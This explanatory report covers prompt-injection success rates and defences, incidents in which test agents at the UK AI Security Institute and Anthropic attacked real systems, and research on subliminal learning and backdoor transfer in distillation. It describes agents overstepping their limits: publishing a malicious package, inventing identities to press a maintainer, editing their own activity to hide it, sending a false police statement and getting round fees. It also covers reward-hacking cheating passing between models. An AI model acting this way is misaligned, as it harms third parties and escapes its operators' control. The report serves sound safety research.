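Older models show the same effect on a larger scale. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as The Decoder reported, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and more than 99% with 100. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. That result did not carry over to tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen, where the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

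Anthropic considers 200 attempts generous to the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are targeting and repeated attempts make discovery more likely. This reasoning applies better to an attack on one company than to text that many agents read. If an email has a 0.1% chance of redirecting each of 1,000 independent agents, the chance that it redirects at least one is 63%. In practice, many of those agents will run on the same model and react similarly, so the attacker may fail with almost all of them or succeed with many.

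### Whether training can solve the problem

People who expect training to solve the problem can point to rapid progress. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, attacks succeeded much less often against some models. In Anthropic's browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. Both were tested without safeguards, so the improvement came from the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reflects the optimism that followed.

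Progress is uneven, however, and more capable models evidently aren't always more robust. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but did almost as badly in the same browser test, at 29.7%. The smaller Sonnet 5 did better than either, at 0.93%.

The strongest result so far is for a complete product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the agent would check its actions automatically for most users instead of asking them for approval each time. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 test scenarios ten times each. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, suggested the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

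If the 720 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 distinct scenarios, and no sample of known attacks can show how a system will fare against a new kind of attack. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode (Willison, 2026). According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant succeeded in three and four of five runs.

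Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of attacks worked, while Rehberger searched for one that would work, which is closer to what a real attacker does.

Willison thinks that the system around the model must assume that the model can be fooled. Suppliers of filters advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, but Willison argues that even 99% is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. In September 2025, *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers should learn from Victorian bridge builders, who allowed for unreliable iron by building in redundancy. Willison objected that this approach doesn't suit security, because attackers, unlike weak iron, look for the point where a system will fail. For the same reason, a second safeguard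 adds less protection than its own success rate implies if an attacker can find text that gets past both.

Past fixes also support Willison's view. Researchers have demonstrated data theft through prompt injection in commercial products since 2023. Suppliers fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left, which did not require a model that could recognise the planted text.

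OpenAI has taken a similar position. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 the company said prompt injection might never be fully solved. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's guidance from March 2026 is to limit what an attacker can achieve after manipulating an agent. One reason is that effective attacks increasingly resemble the persuasion fraudsters use on people, so they are hard to recognise by their wording. Kasneci and Kasneci go further and recommend that the model only propose actions, while separate software decides whether to authorise them. That software should refuse if it can't establish where an instruction came from.

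In practice, both sides put safeguards around the model, but they disagree about whether another AI model can serve as one. Anthropic's classifier is itself a trained model, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. Willison prefers fixed rules, such as a block on outbound requests, because they apply however an attack is worded. The evidence favours fixed rules wherever a single successful attack would be disastrous, since no published test comes close to showing that a model will withstand every attack. For an agent that can only add reminders to a calendar, a success rate of one attack in a thousand may be good enough.

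Fixed rules can only restrict actions that somebody has identified in advance as unsafe. A rule about recipients can keep the price list from reaching a stranger, but it can't check whether the assistant has described the supplier's terms honestly. Designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data have the same limit when the task is to report what the untrusted data contains. Against such harms, the worker still depends on how well the model resists misleading text, so better training directly reduces the risk.

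## What agents have done with an open internet connection

An agent with an open internet connection can harm people who have never dealt with its user or developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents had targeted real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's agents had to escape a sealed environment before breaking into Hugging Face. In the other cases, the agents already had open internet access, so those cases show more directly what an agent may do when its task is difficult and it can reach the internet.

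### What a connection adds

If an agent damages something in a sealed sandbox, the operator can delete the sandbox and start again. With an open connection, the agent can reach systems that belong to people and companies who have not agreed to take part. Some of them have left passwords or access keys exposed, so what the agent can do depends partly on how careful they have been. The agent can also open accounts, which let it write on sites where it could previously only read. Anything it leaves there, such as code or a message, stays available to people and other agents after the run ends.

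An operator can stop an agent but often can't undo what it has done. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent published a harmful software package on a public site, which removed it in less than an hour. By then, 15 systems outside the test had installed the package, and deleting the agent's sandbox would not have removed it from them.

An internet connection probably also makes an agent more likely to attempt something harmful, because an agent that can't complete its task can always find something else to try online, whereas in a sealed environment it eventually runs out of options.

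### A British test with the connection deliberately open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates what advanced models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a test from late July 2026 that compared a new *cyber range*, a simulated network where agents practise attacks, with an existing one. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a security challenge on the two ranges.

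AISI switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full ability. It also left internet access open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Ordinary users of these models can't do either, but both were common practice among evaluators.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

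Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but the comparison is inexact. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Some later agents also found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them, so an agent can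 write prompt injections as well as receive them.

These attempts failed because people were careful. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It concluded that people narrowly avoided harm in several cases, through vigilance rather than any technical barrier. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, but none needed to because they already had open internet access.

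AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The challenge was hard, and the agents kept looking for a way through. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction AISI had not thought clearly necessary for models whose training already covers such behaviour.

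The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its security team noticed the activity only through unusual outbound traffic. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". At AISI, the same access that had been reasonable with earlier models became dangerous with more capable ones, whereas the email assistant in the first section became riskier because the same model gained more access.

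AISI has not established whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Its analysis has so far given mixed results on when an agent knew this and how far it believed the whole situation was a fictional exercise.

### Tests that should have been offline

The same uncertainty affects four incidents at Anthropic, where the agents had a better reason to be confused. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on July 30. In September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth, from January, and published a detailed assessment of the models' behaviour. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

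All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in each prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

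| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the agent did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (one run) | The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable | Gained control of a third party's machine, harvested passwords and read one person's private information | The agent used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and copied user data | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
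| Mythos 5 (one run) | No known fault | Published a harmful package and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the agent prepared another package |
| Internal research model (one run) | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

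When the early version of Opus 4.6 found that it could no longer reach its target, it issued a command to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented the command from working. The agent tried to stop seven more times. Between those attempts, it explored its surroundings, found the open connection and broke into a stranger's machine.

Mythos 5 made a greater effort than the other models. To publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for most Python software, it needed an account, which required an email address. The email services it tried required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. After more than a thousand actions, it found a free email provider that the registry accepted. One of the 15 systems that installed the package belonged to a security company that scans new software, and this system exposed credentials that the agent then used. The agent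 had not targeted this company and had no prior information about it.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the date as 2026, and it never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners began to install the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

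Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models at both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have focused on completing their tests rather than pursuing goals of their own. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models believed the real systems they attacked were simulated.

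### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

The July account relied heavily on what the models wrote in their chains of thought. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both its security arrangements and the models' behaviour (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It now identified two faults, *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. Recklessness means that it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

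To look for biased reasoning, the researchers showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the history of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. So the model could recognise the evidence when shown each result alone, but something about the run prevented it from doing so.

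The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later, the share had fallen to around 15%, and by publication it was close to zero. It rose again to about 40% when the harness next condensed the run's history, so the answers depended on the accumulated history as well as on the evidence.

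*Resampling* tests whether a belief affects what a model does. Researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, change something the model has just read, and let it continue many times. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added technical signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

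Signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. If it had acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, those signs should have made it more careful, so this is probably the strongest evidence against the July account. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

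A reminder to stay within the scope of the task worked less well the more turns the model took after reading it. The model stopped immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this effect momentum and found the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. This pattern resembles the clustering of errors in long tasks, where the model's own history also makes the next error more likely.

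The other models responded to different things. When the researchers asked, Opus 4.7 recognised in 89% of its answers that the company was real. But in 75% of its answers it claimed to have permission to enter the company's system, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When asked who had given this permission, it always admitted that it had none. In continuations of the original transcript, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A prohibition from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

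The internal research model had seemed the most encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. Resampling made this look more like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations from the point where it had recognised a real company. But when the researchers added an instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it abandoned the exercise every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone. This result and the early Opus 4.6's eight attempts to quit suggest that giving models a working way to end a task, which takes little effort, could prevent some of these incidents.

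These methods have weaknesses. The researchers did not rerun whole transcripts, so the model always continued from a history in which it had already begun a course of action. Other AI models simulated some of the tool results and graded most of the answers. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

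### How far models differ in propensity

Four incidents are too few for a comparison between models, particularly since each model faced a different exercise. Anthropic therefore recreated the main elements of the incidents in simulations and ran eight of its models through them. An AI system simulated the environment and adapted it to each model's actions.

In one scenario, the agent could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside its stated scope. The researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a harmful package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another scenario, the agent could complete ordinary software and data engineering work only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The models are listed roughly from older to newer.

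| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary engineering work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took harmful actions in about 80% of capture-the-flag runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but by the company's own figures Sonnet 4.6 did so more often. The models rank quite differently in the two columns, so a model's propensity in one situation is a poor guide to its propensity in another. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

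The absolute figures are probably too high. The system that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real agents face a task that is impossible by legitimate means. Every model that did severe harm in the capture-the-flag task had also first stated, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. In about a quarter of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

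The models never did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real, but this is only a weak defence of them. Mythos 5 had also concluded that its situation was not real when it was on the real internet. Behaving well only when the situation looks real gives little protection if the model is bad at judging what is real. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this, because models spend much of it in simulated environments and may come to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

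Training probably also explains some of the differences between models. In some of Anthropic's training tasks, a legitimate obstacle leaves no permitted solution, and the company rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and a second without them. Employees found the second more usable, and Anthropic released it, which it now considers a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

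Reward hacking seems to have the opposite effect. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks it could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. That fits OpenAI's finding that faulty training tasks had taught its agents to probe their surroundings.

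Biased reasoning is less common in newer models. Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke it and ran each model through every scenario five times. On the same ten-point scale, Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

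### Lapses in ordinary web tasks

In a capture-the-flag exercise, agents are told to attack a computer, so Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, is more informative about everyday work. It describes milder lapses by agents, some in tests and some in the company's own use of Claude. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the agents had been working on tasks that involved finding resources online.

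In some cases, an agent exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a requirement to provide a token or pay a fee for data, or got past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour to be much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

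In the best-known case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was being tested when it sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*). Anthropic noticed two months later. Limits on hacking ability would not have prevented this, because the model needed only an internet connection and a web form that anyone could fill in.

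Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents, a decision Europa Press also covered in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Сизов adds that the company doesn't yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Many customers buy agents for those skills, and their agents still have internet access.

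### Failed configuration or misaligned behaviour

It is easy to argue that misconfiguration caused Anthropic's four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes them to the misconfigured connection and "not a model deciding to break out". All four happened in environments from the same supplier, and Anthropic believes none would have happened if those environments had been isolated as intended. The prompts made the problem worse, because a model wrongly told that it has no internet access has some reason to doubt that the systems it finds are real. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the instruction remains valid even if the connection is open.

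But this explanation doesn't account for the differences between models in the same position. When the researchers replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined every time. The explanation also doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it had recognised as real. It only partly fits the British test, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose and some of the agents that overstepped had a solvable task.

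The two readings concern different factors in the risk product. The open connection determined what the agents could do and whether anything would stop them, while the models' biased reasoning and recklessness determined how likely they were to try. Closing the connection would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents with any model, and a more cautious model would probably have prevented the worst of them even with the connection open. The evidence of misaligned behaviour is strongest for Mythos 5, which continued at the same rate when the signs that a system was real became hard to ignore. It is weakest for the early version of Opus 4.6, which repeatedly tried to quit. But that model never questioned whether it was allowed to attack the systems it found, and Anthropic has studied it less closely than the others.

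### What this means for ordinary use

The published counts don't give a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which an agent could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. In the British test, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since AISI counted any unsanctioned action and Anthropic looked for unauthorised access to real systems. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in conditions such as the model, the difficulty of the task and how easily the agent could find a way out. There were also fewer distinct mistakes than runs, because four of Anthropic's seven runs with break-ins repeated the same mistake about the same company.

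Ordinary use differs from these tests in ways that mostly reduce the risk. Users rarely ask an agent to attack anything, and their models have safeguards switched on. Anthropic points out that hacking tests also favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Anthropic applied its product safeguards to the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three near the start. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two, but would have blocked only 7% of the actions in the incident with the internal research model.

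The cyber classifiers did so well partly because the instructions described an attack from the beginning. They would be less likely to react to an agent that sends a false statement to the police or finds a way around a fee, since neither looks much like hacking. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's view is plausible for break-ins that last many hours but less convincing for smaller lapses, because several models often tried to leave their sandbox in simulated engineering work unrelated to security.

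Impossible and half-specified tasks are common in everyday work. An office worker may ask an agent to find a report that is behind a paywall, or to complete a form without giving it one of the required details. A careful agent would ask the worker what to do. In the October cases, agents with an open connection sometimes found another way to get access or filled in the form anyway, and whoever ran the website bore the consequences.

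## Training one model on another's output

Training on another model's output can make an agent more dangerous even if its tools and permissions stay the same, because training, unlike reading another agent's notes, changes the agent's weights.

### How distillation works

Developers call this kind of training *distillation*. It usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems.
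2. An existing model, the *teacher*, answers them.
3. The developer filters the answers and discards any that are malformed, wrong or unsafe.
4. Another model, the *student*, trains on the remaining prompts and answers. At each point in an answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable.

The student is often a finished model, and the extra training is then a form of *fine-tuning*. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Suppose a sentence begins "The meeting is on" and the teacher gives Monday a 60% chance and Tuesday 30%. The teacher's text would include only the day it picked, so the student would not see how likely each option was. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it at each token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through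 Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that probabilities passed on a teacher's preferences more consistently than text did, and with less training.

Developers distil mainly to get much of a teacher's ability in a smaller or cheaper model. The student also tends to pick up the teacher's behavioural traits, such as its tone, preferences and caution. Much of this is ordinary imitation of traits visible in the training data, as when a student trained on curt answers becomes curt. But some traits can pass through data that shows no sign of them.

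### The number experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this, which they called *subliminal learning*, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026). They turned one copy of a reference model into a teacher with a particular trait, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation). One such prompt tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.

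The researchers then gave the teacher requests unrelated to owls, such as continuing a list of numbers. They removed every answer that referred to the trait or broke the required format, and trained a student on the rest. The student was a fresh copy of the reference model without the owl prompt. A control student received the same training on numbers from a reference model without the trait. When asked for their favourite animal, the owl teacher's student named the owl more often than the control student did. Any fine-tuning can shift a model's answers, so only the difference from the control is evidence that the trait came from the teacher. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or chains of thought.

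Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights anyone can download. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. They added politicians to the list of possible favourites, and one of them, Donald Trump, had a very large effect. With Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named him in about 0.06% of answers, and the student of a pro-Trump teacher named him in about 78%. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

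Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass to a student in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report results for a similar setup, in which a teacher with a malicious system prompt wrote number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time, up from 0% before training. When Meta's Llama was both teacher and student, the rate was only 0.6%.

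### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a student and a teacher start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs doesn't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument in symbols. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the change that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. Let f(θ) be the outputs that the student learns to copy. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about

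f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive step size. To see whether the step points towards the teacher, multiply it by the direction in which the teacher moved:

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. The product is zero only if the copied outputs contain no information about the teacher's change. If the teacher came from a small training step on some task, the same inequality implies that the student's step doesn't make the student worse at that task, and usually makes it slightly better.

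The proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, the teacher to have moved only a short way from them, and the student to take a single small step while imitating the teacher. Real distillation involves thousands of steps, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the later ones still move the student towards the teacher. It also doesn't show that the student will change enough for anyone to notice, or that it will acquire the particular trait a developer is worried about. It doesn't apply to models with different starting weights, so it neither predicts nor rules out transfer between them.

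*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many training steps in small networks for recognising handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs for images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, the student classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

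The student's updates pointed towards better digit recognition in about 78% of steps, but only slightly, and were otherwise nearly unrelated to it. When the researchers removed this small component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism can continue over a whole training run, at least in a very small network.

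Zhang and Chen show how the mechanism can fail. Their teacher model had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student learned to copy only the teacher's answers about digits. In a narrow conventional network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as the teacher. In networks of the type usually used for images, it hardly ever did, because the digit answers contained almost no information about the change that caused the teacher's error. In the experiments with random noise, transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student.

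### How robust the effect is

Subliminal learning has also occurred in later experiments, but their results differ on how easily it happens. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the Ministral model. Even Qwen sometimes became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

*Towards understanding subliminal learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", the points in a sequence where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. When training ignored those tokens, the effect disappeared.

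In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. Most experiments on subliminal learning use *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights.

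The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's standard system prompt. It named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

Tang and colleagues dispute that LoRA is necessary for transfer. They observed it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a research model less than a fortieth the size of the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used. Both results may be right, since the models and training settings differ so much. But if Nief and colleagues are right about larger models, companies that train all of a student model's weights face less risk than the headline results suggest.

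### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Qwen. If this always held, a developer could avoid subliminal learning by choosing a teacher model from a different family than the student.

The rule holds fairly well for number sequences. Liu and colleagues generated sequences with malicious versions of Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma, then trained each model on the sequences it rated as showing the trait most strongly. Qwen gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after training on the malicious Qwen's sequences. The rate was below 1% in all six pairings of different models.

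Tang and colleagues found that preferences could transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, but the effect was usually weak. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the teacher's preference more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

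Traits seem to pass more easily between different models when the training text covers a wider range of subjects. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits deliberately planted in training data were passed on regardless of which models wrote the data and learned from it, despite all 11 data-level defences tested. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) attributes such transfer to the wide range of subjects in the prompts.

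*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. A *steering vector* is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, such as towards talking about cats. Blank and colleagues found that a trait prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

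Some effects of adding a steering vector depend on its meaning, which different models share, and others are peculiar to one model. A list of numbers can probably carry only the peculiar effects, which a different model would not pick up. Answers on a wide range of subjects have more room for a slight slant that any model can pick up. Real distillation data is usually much more like these answers than like lists of numbers, so using a different base model protects less than the experiments with numbers imply.

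### Related traits, skills and hidden triggers

The student may not acquire exactly the trait the teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's preference for each of 30 colours, animals or cities. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a student only for the trait found in its teacher may therefore miss a related one.

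Skills can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions (*Beyond Owls*). Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the researchers limited the training of both models to certain parts of the network. A control student scored 26.6%. The best single steering vector the researchers found reached only 48.8%, so the explanation from Blank and colleagues seems to fit simple preferences better than skills.

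The same researchers also transferred a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, from a teacher model to a student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. After training only on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat in a chess game that it couldn't win fairly. Its student, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. This is worrying because such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked to agents that attack systems outside their task. However, Dubiński and colleagues chose conditions that favoured transfer. The teacher and student always shared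 a base model, and in some experiments, including the chess one, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

### Unsafe habits in distilled agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) used more realistic data. The researchers trained a Llama teacher to delete things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 kinds of words related to deletion, and trained a student on the rest.

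The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken a service's rules. The student could delete the account, suspend it or flag it for review. In one version, the student only had to state a plan. In another, it could investigate first, and software carried out its actions in a simulated environment.

Distillation can change an agent's behaviour even if the teacher has no dangerous habit, so the experiment included two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on unrelated tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

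| Model | Chose a destructive action first (plan only) | Attempts that ended in destruction (actions carried out) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before distillation | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

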